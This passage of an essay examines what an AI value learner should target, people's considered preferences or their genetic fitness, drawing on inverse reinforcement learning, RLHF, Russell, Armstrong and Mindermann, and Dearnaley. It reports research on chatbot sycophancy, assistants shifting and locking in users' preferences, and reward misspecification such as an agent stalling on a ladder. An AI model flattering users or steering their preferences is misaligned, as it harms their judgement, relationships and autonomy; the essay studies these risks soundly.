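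Many of these cases don't reflect people's considered preferences, since a man who wants to hit his brother during an argument will usually be glad the next day that he didn't. But some people still want revenge after years of thinking about it. In 1965 raiders killed the headman of a small Yanomamö village. Ten years later, his people were still attacking the group that had killed him, and before each raid the women drank some of his ashes to strengthen the men's resolve.

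But even among the Yanomamö, some men did not want to fight. Some who turned back from raids, saying they felt ill or had stepped on a thorn, privately told Chagnon that they had been frightened. Other men mocked those who often turned back, and tried to seduce their wives. So a man might have kept raiding under that pressure without wanting to.

### Harsanyi and Russell on malice

The economist John Harsanyi faced this problem in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, weighting everyone's equally. He counted something close to considered preferences, but left out any that were clearly antisocial, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

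The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the idea to machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). He favours value learning in which the AI remains uncertain about what people want. He separates a person's own well-being from how much she cares about someone else's. If Alice's well-being is *w*ₐ, Bob's is *w*ᵦ and *c* is how much Alice cares about Bob, her overall utility is

*U*ₐ = *w*ₐ + *c* × *w*ᵦ

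If *c* is positive, Alice is happier when Bob does well. If it is zero, she doesn't care. If it is negative, she is happier when he suffers.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a well-being of 10. Bob is indifferent to Alice, but Alice hates Bob so much that *c*, the weight she gives his well-being, is −1.5. Her utility is 10 − 15 = −5, his is 10, and the total is 5. Alice asks an AI to wreck Bob's workshop, which would reduce his well-being to 6. Her utility would rise to 10 − 9 = 1, and the total would rise to 7. An AI that added up utilities would therefore wreck the workshop. If it left out Alice's malice and counted only well-being, it would refuse, because the total would fall from 20 to 16.

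Few people hate anyone that much. If *c* were −0.5, wrecking the workshop would raise Alice's utility by only 2, less than the 4 Bob would lose. But if three people each hated Bob that much, they would gain 6 together, and the AI would wreck the workshop. A mild dislike can therefore justify persecution if enough people share it, which is a serious danger for an unpopular minority.

Russell agrees with Harsanyi that a machine has no duty to help one person hurt another, and thinks designers may reasonably build this in, with some caution. He warns that envy and pride are much more common than sadism and have a similar mathematical form. Someone who takes pride in having the best garden in the street is a little happier when the neighbours' roses die. An AI that ignored every satisfaction of this kind would ignore much of what people enjoy.

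### What justifies leaving malice out?

Harsanyi's justification was that we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards those people. Goodwill towards Alice can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob, because the same goodwill extends to Bob. This excludes only the hostile part of Alice from the moral community.

This idea is attractive, but it is a moral judgement that an AI could not find by adding up preferences. Alice might say that her hatred of Bob is her deepest and most considered wish, and that an AI that ignores it is not treating her equally.

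The suffering Alice would cause Bob is a better reason for the exclusion than mutual protection, because he would suffer just as much if she were invulnerable. Mutual protection does give most people a reason to agree to the exclusion. Alice hates Bob, but somebody may hate Alice, so she is safer if AI systems help nobody take revenge. But a dictator with loyal guards has little to fear from his enemies, so this argument does not work for him. If mutual protection were the only reason for the exclusion, the exclusion would depend on circumstances, just as the genetic target's ban on murder does.

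A defender of the genetic target could use the same reasoning to tell an AI to spread a man's genes without hurting anyone. That would be a great improvement, but like the rule that surrogate mothers must consent, it comes from concern for people, not their genes. It also removes much more of the genetic target than excluding malice removes from what a person wants. Without her malice, Alice can still want a long life, good friends and a better garden. But if what is good for a gene variant is a larger share of the population, an AI that may not benefit one variant at another's expense can't benefit any of them, because one variant can gain share only if another loses it.

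Excluding malice also requires judgements about particular cases. A woman who wants a court to jail her son's killer wants another person to suffer, but she may want it for justice or to protect others. A chess player wants her opponent to lose, but the opponent agreed to play. An AI would have to consider why people want such things and whether the other person consented. Harsanyi's exclusion may also miss some of the wishes about neighbours' lives that worried Gabriel, because people can interfere out of goodwill.

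### Would evolved values be tribal?

One participant in an online discussion proposed defining "human values" as the evolved moral intuitions that the great majority of people share, and simpler evolved tastes such as liking flowers and mild weather. This definition would give no answer where people disagree.

A critic replied that values taken from evolutionary psychology would probably be tribal. Most people think others have a right not to be killed, but the critic suspected that in practice "others" often means members of their own tribe. Concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. People have also evolved a desire for power and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. The critic added that people split roughly in half over political values, which they cannot satisfy separately, so there may be little agreement to find.

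The proposer accepted that values were tribal on the savannah, but argued that tribal values no longer make sense. Eight billion people now share a global culture, some of their alliances have nuclear weapons, and extinction is permanent. A sensible person should therefore regard the whole species, along with its pets, as their tribe. Thinking of a tribe as a couple of hundred people has, in the proposer's view, been maladaptive for millennia. The critic answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

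The proposer is right that a war between nuclear powers could be a disaster for everyone's descendants. But this argument, like the one from modern law, makes peace depend on the danger of retaliation, so it gives a powerful group no reason to spare a small one that has no weapons or allies. If we think the small group matters anyway, we are relying on concern for its members, which some of us have but natural selection did not reliably produce.

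Miller, the evolutionary psychologist, also argues that as long as living things reproduce and compete for limited resources, evolution will leave them with some conflicts of interest, so an AI can't be fully aligned with all of humanity. He suggests that if people were building rocket ships, most might be happier to see the ships attack their enemies than settle the galaxy. But he reports that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

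An AI could learn that ranking and still not know whose murder people object to. When a Yanomamö village splits and the halves go to war, some men have close relatives on the other side. Chagnon found that these men often refused to join the raids because they did not want their relatives harmed, and that nobody thought less of them for it. The same men might willingly raid a village where they had no relatives.

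## Could a learning system tell the two targets apart?

Suppose an assistant has watched a woman choose between a doughnut and a plate of greens hundreds of times, and she took the doughnut four times out of five. An AI that serves her preferences and an AI that serves her genes would draw opposite conclusions from this record, and hundreds more choices of the same kind would not show which was right.

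### From choices to goals

To infer a reward from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how people choose. If people always took the better option, a woman who sometimes picks the greens would be hard to explain. Researchers therefore usually assume that people take the better option more often, and that they do so more reliably when the difference is large:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*Δ*R*))

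Here Δ*R* is how much more reward A gives than B, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If *β* is zero, she is equally likely to pick either. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and AI researchers independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

The method can work well. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But those researchers could safely assume that drivers want to reach their destinations, whereas with food the goal itself is in dispute.

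The woman picks the doughnut 80 per cent of the time, so the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If *β* is 1, the formula gives Δ*R* = ln 4, about 1.39. If *β* is 2, the doughnut still has the higher reward, but the gap is half as large, because her choices reveal only the product of *β* and Δ*R*.

### Two explanations for the same doughnuts

The simplest explanation is that she likes the taste of the doughnut more, by 1.39 units, and chooses sensibly.

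Another is that her appetite is directed at fitness but relies on an outdated assumption that calories are scarce. Under that assumption, the doughnut is worth 1.39 more than the greens, so she takes it 80 per cent of the time. In fact she has plenty of calories, and the greens are worth 1 more than the doughnut. If her appetite reflected this, she would take the doughnut only 1 / (1 + *e*) of the time, or about 27 per cent.

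Both explanations predict that she will choose doughnuts 80 per cent of the time, so observing more of her choices can't favour either one. An AI that initially assigned them equal probability would still do so after watching her for years. Yet it should buy doughnuts if the first explanation is right and steer her towards greens if the second is.

This problem is general. People act on both what they want and what they believe, and Rawat and Rust show that behaviour alone is not enough to work out both. By their count, a problem with only two situations and two possible actions has eleven unknown numbers, while observing behaviour supplies only two numbers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model left out. The 1.39 may therefore include a mistake about calories as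 well as liking.

Economists have several ways to break such ties. They often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which would rule out the second explanation only by assuming that the woman makes no mistake. Sometimes they instead assume that they know a person's goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so researchers can use their serves to work out what they believe about their chances. Someone who assumed that the woman's goal was genetic fitness could work out her mistaken beliefs about calories in the same way, but her choices would not justify that assumption.

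The assistant would learn more from a change of circumstances. Suppose it offers her a doughnut that tastes the same but has almost no calories, and tells her so. If she wants the taste, she should still choose it 80 per cent of the time. If she wants the energy and believes the assistant, she should choose it less often. This experiment could show that she isn't consciously seeking calories.

One could defend the second explanation by saying that the outdated assumption is in her taste buds, which a label doesn't affect. The prediction is then 80 per cent again. But an assumption that no information can change is very hard to distinguish from a taste. The only remaining difference is whether the AI tries to satisfy it or correct it.

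### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result by dividing a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if an AI knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, any reward is compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching her in more circumstances therefore can't solve the problem unless the AI assumes something about how rational she is.

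Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. A third is that she wants the opposite and always chooses as badly as she can. These explanations are simple because each needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

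A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Including details like this would make the program longer. Even if the AI found the realistic explanation, a version that reversed both her preferences and how she acts on them would be almost as short and fit her behavior equally well. She would choose doughnuts just as often if she hated them and always chose what she liked least.

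The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. But the basic point that any reward fits any behaviour does not depend on the programming language or on realistic explanations being longer.

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. It compares this to Hume's point that an *ought* can't be derived from an *is*. People can judge each other's wants and errors, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

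Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether evolution could supply the missing assumptions. The idea is that many biases would have been sensible in ancestral environments, which could help an AI work out how people plan. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". An AI that assumed the woman with the doughnuts was pursuing genetic fitness would find many errors in her diet, but that goal would be the AI's own assumption rather than something it had learned from her.

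Other assumptions favour what the person wants. A designer might assume that adults usually choose fairly well among familiar foods, or that if a woman says she regrets a choice, that is some evidence it was a mistake. Neither assumption is certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

A learning system could also look inside the person, at the calculation behind an action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have worked out from his manner that his hand is better. Different calculations would produce the same action in the two cases.

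Researchers could test whether the woman's brain responds to sweetness, energy or something else. That might separate a liking for sweetness from a liking for energy, but it would be unlikely to reveal a calculation about descendants, since no known signal in the body tracks them. Researchers would still have to decide what each brain signal meant, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann also raise.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward. For example, they could pay the woman to pick whichever plate has fewer calories. Her wrong answers would show how she misjudges calories, and the AI could allow for this when interpreting her other choices. Researchers could also pay her to guess which meal would do more for her fertility. That would measure how well she understands fertility, but not whether she pursues it when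 nobody is paying her.

### When an AI treats a means as an end

Besides separating wants from errors, the AI has to separate what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

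Marklund and colleagues show that valuing the means even a little, as well as the end, can lead an AI to the worst possible outcome. Their example has three states, which we can think of as a runner's days. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her. A hard training day is worth −1, because she hates it, but it lets her run a race the next day, which is worth 20. After each race she has, on average, 15 ordinary days before she can train again. She therefore gains 19 points every 17 days on average, or about 1.12 a day.

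Now suppose her assistant notices that she chooses to train, so it wrongly values each training day at 2 points. By its scoring, the racing plan earns 22 points in 17 days, or about 1.29 a day, while training every day earns 2 a day. So the assistant books training every day and never enters her for a race. Her true score is then −1 a day, the lowest any plan could give.

An even smaller error can do the same damage if the race is valuable and rare enough. Marklund and colleagues also show that a common way of learning from human choices can produce the error. People comparing two short clips of an AI's behaviour tend to favour the one that ends in a promising position, and the system learns to value the position itself. In one experiment, an AI learning to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

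The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings. Some of the problem may also be avoidable. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a different choice rule that scores a clip by both what happened in it and how promising its last position is, so the system can learn the two separately.

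### What if tastes are only a means to fitness?

Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists similarly explain desires for food and play as built-in rewards for proxies. A defender of the genetic target could go further and argue that the woman with the doughnut may be like the AI on the ladder, because she has stopped at sweetness, which was a step towards having descendants.

If that were the right description, an AI should give her enjoyment no weight of its own, since even a small weight on a means can crowd out the end. It would have to disregard her enjoyment of food, sex, friendship and perhaps music, except where they led to more copies of her genes. It could replace her meals with a nutritious paste if that helped her conceive.

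But what matters is the person's own goal, as in the example of the taxi and the train. The runner would gladly stop training if there were no more races, but people still like cake at eighty, when they are unlikely to have more children.

By this test, the doughnut's taste is an end for the woman who eats it. The danger is then the reverse of the one on the ladder. An AI that mistook her ends for means would drop them whenever it found a quicker way to something she doesn't want.

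An AI that attributed the goal of fitness to the woman would also have a reason to overrule her. It would count eating most of her doughnuts and taking contraceptive pills as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when an AI believes someone is choosing badly by her own standards, it can raise its estimate of her reward by taking the choice away from her.

### What would each AI need to know?

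An AI that aims to satisfy the woman needs to find out what she enjoys, what she chooses and what she would want if she knew more. It can offer her substitutes, ask her to rate her meals, and tell her what is in the food to see whether she changes her mind. This evidence is imperfect, but it arrives within days, and she can object when the AI gets it wrong.

An AI that aims to spread her genes needs mostly different evidence. It would need her age, hormone levels and medical history, as well as studies of how diet affects ovulation. It would also need the number of her close relatives and their plans for children. If its goal depended on which genetic variants spread, it would need her genome and her family's. Her tastes would matter mainly for predicting whether she would follow its advice.

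If the AI's goal is instead to provide what her tastes evolved to obtain, it needs hypotheses about the past. It could compare the genes for taste receptors in different species and study what our ancestors ate. As with sweetness, this evidence may not settle what a taste evolved to obtain, and asking her would not help.

Her choices can't distinguish the two targets, but in practice designers usually favour one when they decide what evidence to collect.

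### Training on ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, makers of AI chatbots show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, usually with the same choice rule as in the doughnut example. If raters prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time, its score should be about 1.39 higher than the other's. The makers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

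Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem, so a rater can only give a preference. Nobody asks the raters which poem would do more to spread their genes, so by default the chatbot learns a form of personal preference.

Ratings are a limited guide to what people want, though. The raters may not be the people who later use the chatbot, and they judge an answer before they know how the advice turned out. Lambert adds that preferences drift, even during a long series of comparisons, and that the reward model reduces many considerations to one number. Ratings therefore come closer to what people say they like at the time than to what they would want after reflection. Some developers also write down principles and have an AI judge answers by them, which may bring the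 result closer to considered preferences if the principles are good.

Flattery shows the difference between the two targets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than other people did. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone had left litter hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

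The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes one in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on how right they had been, and about 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality.

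The experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. The quarrels were fairly minor, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the ratings. But they point out that positive feedback could make flattery worse, because developers train models to match users' immediate preferences. A man who would rather keep his friend than win the argument might still give the highest rating to an answer that leads him to lose that friend.

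The developers could check for this by asking him a month later whether the advice had helped, or by asking the friend.

### When the AI changes what it is learning

The flattering chatbot changed people's opinion of their own conduct within one conversation. An assistant that someone uses every day for years could influence their preferences, then learn the preferences it helped create. Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple case in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the product and infers that they really like it.

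Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a less obvious case. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, assume that an assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and acts on it. The estimate moves towards the user's values, but his reliance on the assistant also pulls his values towards the estimate. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, their equations are

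*M*ₙₑₓₜ = *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*)

*V*ₙₑₓₜ = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*V* is what the user values, *M* is the assistant's estimate of *V*, and *E* is what would suit the user's present circumstances. *λ* is how fast the assistant learns, *α* is how strongly it influences the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience.

Suppose a man's doctor tells him to eat less salt. On a scale from 0 (his old taste) to 1 (a taste for much less salty food), his taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance each month without an assistant (*w* = 0.1), so it reaches 0.65 after ten months. Now suppose he has an assistant that starts with an accurate estimate of his old taste and cooks according to its estimate as it learns. If it learns slowly (*λ* = 0.1) and has a fairly strong influence (*α* = 0.3), his taste reaches only 0.33 in the same time, because the assistant's cooking reinforces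 his old taste.

Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, and recommend assistants that adapt as people and circumstances change. Their results come from equations and simulations, which show what would happen if assistants had this kind of influence but don't measure how strong it is. They also cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions. In one, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Beliefs differ from tastes, but changing what someone believes can change what they want. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an assistant could have an incentive to make people's preferences more predictable, since predictable people are easier to satisfy.

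Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences are partly formed by the situations in which people express them, so an AI cannot simply learn them without changing them. They propose that designers should regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time. Among other conditions, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not result from manipulation. This research proposal leaves open how an AI would measure either condition.

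Some influence is welcome. The man with the salty diet might ask his assistant to change his taste by reducing the salt a little each week until he stops missing it. If his ratings fell at first, an assistant that had learned only from them would put the salt back.

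## Are there workable targets between the two?

An assistant that learned only from the man's ratings would put the salt back, and one that served his genes would have little reason to prevent a stroke at seventy. Several writers have proposed targets that might avoid both results. Some start from human biology without making genetic fitness the goal, while others start from what people want and correct it.

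### Does the body get a vote?

In his 2022 essay, Geoffrey Miller mainly proposes that an AI should learn the goals of a person's body as well as what her brain wants, and he gives only one sentence to the idea of serving people's germ lines. A thermostat feels nothing, but it has a goal in the sense that it turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Miller argues that the mechanisms that keep blood sugar and body temperature within safe limits have goals in the same sense, as do the body's defences against cancer.

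An AI could not learn these goals by asking, because people know very little about what their organs are doing. It would need sensors on or in the body and a detailed understanding of how each organ evolved. Miller thinks researchers may need decades to reach that understanding. If bodily goals are crucial, he thinks developers should wait for it before building AI as capable as people. A commenter on his essay replied that developers could tell an AI to protect bodies and let it work out the details.

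The proposal helps most with people who cannot say what they want, such as babies and patients under anaesthetic, but also with harms that people could not describe in advance. Miller imagines a self-driving car with a fraction of a second to decide how to take an unavoidable crash. As a professor, he would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands, while a dancer might care more about her knees and ankles. The car needs data on how much force a knee can take, but a professor's knees heal the same way as a dancer's, so its priorities have to come from what each passenger wants to do with their body.

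Miller also describes people whose wishes put them in danger. A teenage girl with anorexia thinks she is overweight and should not eat today, while her body shows signs that she could soon die of heart failure. A student who has failed some classes and lost his girlfriend wants to kill himself, though all his other organs are working to keep him alive. Miller suggests that we might want the AI to side with the body in these cases. For the student, that would mean urging him to call his mother and get professional help.

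In other cases, Miller thinks people might want the AI to side with the brain over the body. A patient with a terminal disease and severe chronic pain may want to die while her body still works to keep her alive, and he suggests that an AI might follow the instructions she wrote in advance. He also mentions soldiers and firefighters who risk their lives for others, and asks whether the AI should side with their brains or their bodies.

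Miller gives no rule for deciding between these cases, and a vote among the organs would not provide one. He calculates that the brain would get between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the votes, depending on whether organs voted by weight, number of cells or a similar measure. The rest of the body would outvote the brain every time, including in the dying patient's case. Her heart keeps beating just as the student's does, so nothing about their hearts explains why an AI should treat the two differently.

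The two people differ in what they would want after reflection. Suicidal crises usually pass. In 1978 Richard Seiden reported that, of 515 people stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The dying patient, by contrast, may have held her view for months, knowing what to expect. Considered preferences therefore fit Miller's cases better than bodily goals do, and the AI can still use the body's signals to detect that somebody is in danger.

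Organs also work against each other, so an AI designed to side with a person's body would first have to decide which part to side with. After a kidney transplant, the patient's immune system attacks the new kidney, and doctors suppress the immune system for the patient's sake. In the doughnut example, Miller thinks the body would prefer leafy greens because they would help it live longer. But the hormones that make a woman hungry come partly from her stomach, and if her gut works like a mouse's, some of its cells favour sugar.

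### The rewards people are born with

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin starts with a test for any proposed target. If an AI scores a person's life by some set of her values, and those values are a good target, then a high-scoring life should be good for her. Butlin applies the test by checking whether such a life would contain the things that objective list theories count as good, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any target that would give a high score to life in Nozick's experience machine.

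He applies the test to a person's innate reward function, her inborn likes and dislikes. Most people innately like food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and dislike injury and illness. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. If a woman had grown up in another country, she would love different dishes and people, but she would have learned to love them from the same inborn rewards. Butlin therefore considers the reward function her most fundamental set of values, and so a natural candidate for an AI to learn.

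A life full of such rewards might be a good one. It would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, and if only real friends and relatives can supply enough social reward, it would include them too. Knowledge and achievement are the most likely to be missing. But people seem to enjoy learning for its own sake, and some researchers propose that this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding. For example, suppose a child makes ten mistakes on her first try at a puzzle, then six, then five, then five again. If her reward is the drop in mistakes, she gets 4, then 1, then 0, and she needs a harder puzzle to keep getting rewards. An AI that aimed to give her a rewarding life would then have to keep her learning.

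Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the brain has to work out how rewarding a meal is and generate the reward signal itself, rather than receiving it from the world, so someone could produce a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly. Second, if pleasure is the same thing as reward, a delightful life in the experience machine would score very well, though this need not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of it. Third, people may not have a single reward function for an AI to learn. The brain seems to have several systems for learning what is valuable, perhaps with different rewards, and the whole framework may be a poor description of how people choose.

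If people have several reward functions, an AI might still find a reasonable compromise between them. Brain stimulation is a worse problem, because an AI that understood a person's reward function perfectly would be better at finding ways to increase that person's reward without improving their life.

### Is the goal the ice cream or the reward?

A writer in an online discussion of AI distinguishes two things people call a goal. A *target state* is what a person's actions are meant to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A *success metric* is the measure by which they learn which states are worth pursuing, such as the value their brain's reward signals convey when they eat one. An AI that serves the person's target states will bring them ice cream, but one that serves their success metric will look for whatever raises that measure most, which might be stimulating their brain with an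 electrode.

Alex Turner, who doubted that genes can specify what people value, makes a related point about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes what a learning system pursues, but that the system usually won't come to pursue reward itself. He also argues that rewards don't measure how good outcomes are. If the same is true of people, a woman's reward function explains how she came to love ice cream but doesn't show how much it matters to her now.

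The writer who drew the distinction agrees that people rarely pursue reward as such, but thinks Turner goes too far. To decide whether to risk trying pistachio, someone who knows she likes vanilla needs some common measure for comparing a familiar pleasure with the chance of a better one. That is a good reason to think reward continues to play a part in how she learns, but it doesn't show that reward is what an AI should supply.

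The reward function comes between a person's genes and what she wants. Selection favoured brains whose rewards tended to raise fitness, and those rewards then taught people to want things such as ice cream and sex with a condom. An AI that targets the reward instead of the ice cream has gone one step back in this sequence, and another step would take it to fitness. The same objection applies to both steps, since the person wants the ice cream.

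Kaj Sotala, who argued that selection has no goal, takes what people have learned to want as the target. His *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) suggests that values are concepts people form from situations that rewarded them in the past, and then care about for their own sake. He thinks an AI should attend mainly to what people like, rather than what they only feel driven towards. In one experiment, children chose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and received whichever tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often kept pointing at the five, although they understood the rule. An AI that learned only from their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats. Sotala calls his emphasis on liking a preliminary conjecture, and it has an obvious gap, since people can like things they would rather do without.

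### Evolved values instead of fitness

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI researcher in Cambridge, was the proposer in the exchange about tribal values. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025), he calls for a definition of human values that rests on an established science, explains why people have the values they do and predicts when those values will mislead them. The AI would learn which outcomes people evolved to prefer, including the compromises that let them live together. For example, a man may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but he has also evolved to accept that most of it is not his.

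Dearnaley's argument for making AI serve people starts by comparing an AI to a beaver's dam. The dam has no fitness of its own, and evolution shapes it to benefit the beavers that build it. He likewise regards an AI as a tool that should benefit its makers. But a dam benefits beavers by helping them leave descendants, so the comparison, taken strictly, would give the AI a genetic target. Dearnaley instead wants it to serve people's well-being and evolved values, because engineers design tools to suit the customer. That reasoning rests on the customer's wishes, which evolutionary psychology helps the engineer predict.

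He does not expect the science to settle every question. In his view, evolved moral intuitions supply only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose there are three possible futures: a society that puts individual freedom first, a society that puts social cohesion first, and human extinction. Almost everyone ranks extinction last, but people disagree about which society is better. Excluding ties, that leaves two possible rankings, and an AI could adopt either and still count as aligned with human values.

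This is a sensible way to treat disagreement, and it avoids inventing a consensus, but it leaves the target with no guidance on many of the questions people argue about. Some of those questions may still have answers, because Dearnaley allows that an evolved preference can depend on circumstances. If people who grow up in dangerous times consistently care more about cohesion, he would count that tendency as part of human values. He also admits that much of evolutionary psychology today consists of plausible but untested stories, and that an AI would have to nearly complete the science to finish learning the target.

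Dearnaley's hardest case is the love of sugar and fat. He expects an AI to ask whether it should go by this taste or by the values of people fully adapted to modern life. The AI might suggest a compromise, or a better version of Ozempic. He says evolutionary psychology does not really answer the question, because it is best at predicting stable situations and ours is changing fast.

Dearnaley points out that societies mostly let people do what they like when little is at stake, but nag them, print warning labels and shame them when more is at stake. He thinks most people want this, since they like sugar but don't want to die. He also thinks our capacity to reflect on our instincts and sometimes override them is itself evolved. He therefore proposes that the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were somewhat "more evolved". When a commenter said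 this was an extension of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, not an alternative to it, Dearnaley agreed that his title had oversimplified.

An AI that went by the values of "more evolved" people might act much like one with the genetic target. Selection acts very weakly on heart attacks at seventy, so people who had fully adapted to modern life might still love doughnuts. But it acts strongly on the number of children people have. In a world with reliable contraception, selection would favour people who disliked using contraception or badly wanted large families. An AI that went by these adapted values might leave a woman's diet almost alone and argue with her about the pill. Dearnaley limits the risk by extending people's evolution only "a certain distance", but does not say how far or how anyone would measure it.

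Another question is why an AI should follow evolved values at all. Dale and Saad examine arguments that a value's evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt it. Dearnaley avoids a direct conflict with these arguments by not claiming that evolved values are correct. But if a woman rejects one of her evolved values after thinking about where it came from, his definition conflicts with her judgement, and his own appeal to reflection supports her judgement.

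### What would people want if they knew more?

Three of these proposals had to be supplemented with considered preferences, which could also be a target on their own. The AI would learn a person's present values and beliefs, correct her factual mistakes, and predict what she would want after thinking it over. This explains why an assistant should respond differently to the suicidal student and the dying patient. It also allows for a woman who understands the effects of eating doughnuts and still wants one.

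An AI needs to know people's reasons to make such predictions. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner owned all the air above his land. After aeroplanes arrived, a record showing only that people preferred unlimited ownership would have implied that every flight was trespassing. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed right because landowners lost little of what they cared about, while everyone gained a new way to travel. An AI could reach the same conclusion only if it knew why people had wanted to own the air.

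Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies the idea to everyone at once. An AI would predict what people would wish for if they were better informed and closer to their own ideals. It would repeat the prediction, starting each time from the improved people it had just imagined. The wishes on which they converged would define its goal.

Requiring people's considered preferences to agree gives some protection that relying on one person's does not. Alice might still want to wreck Bob's workshop after years of reflection, but Bob would still object, so an AI with this goal would have no reason to help her. The requirement may give the AI no guidance on contraception, because people might keep disagreeing however much they learned, unless they agreed that each person should decide for herself.

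Nobody knows whether the process would settle down, or whether it would settle on one answer. Dearnaley makes this criticism, and reports that Yudkowsky himself considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. A simple model shows how reflection can settle down and still fail to give one answer. Let *x* be how much a woman values her career over having a family, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round of reflection strengthens whichever way she already leans:

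*x*ₙₑₓₜ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

If she starts at 0.45, her next values are about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34, and after eight rounds she is below 0.001. If she starts at 0.55, she ends above 0.999. A conversation with a friend the day before might account for the difference in starting values. Both results are what she would want after reflection, so an AI would need another reason to choose between them. Real reflection may magnify small differences less than this equation does, but an AI could not assume so.

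People's preferences can also change without being corrected. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants that an AI might handle changes that come from learning facts or thinking harder, since the later preference is then better informed. But preferences also drift, and people sometimes change them on purpose, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it more. A woman who takes up the cello at forty may care about music at fifty in a way she cannot now imagine. Her later self is no more rational than her present one, so the AI cannot choose between them by asking which is better informed. It might stop her from changing if it favours her present self, or push her to change if it favours the later one.

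An assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking instead of predicting. It can tell the woman what it knows, wait a week before doing anything she cannot undo, and check again. This is slower and less ambitious than extrapolating humanity's wishes, and it works only for people who can answer, but designers could build it for everyday requests.

### What would a good assistant do?

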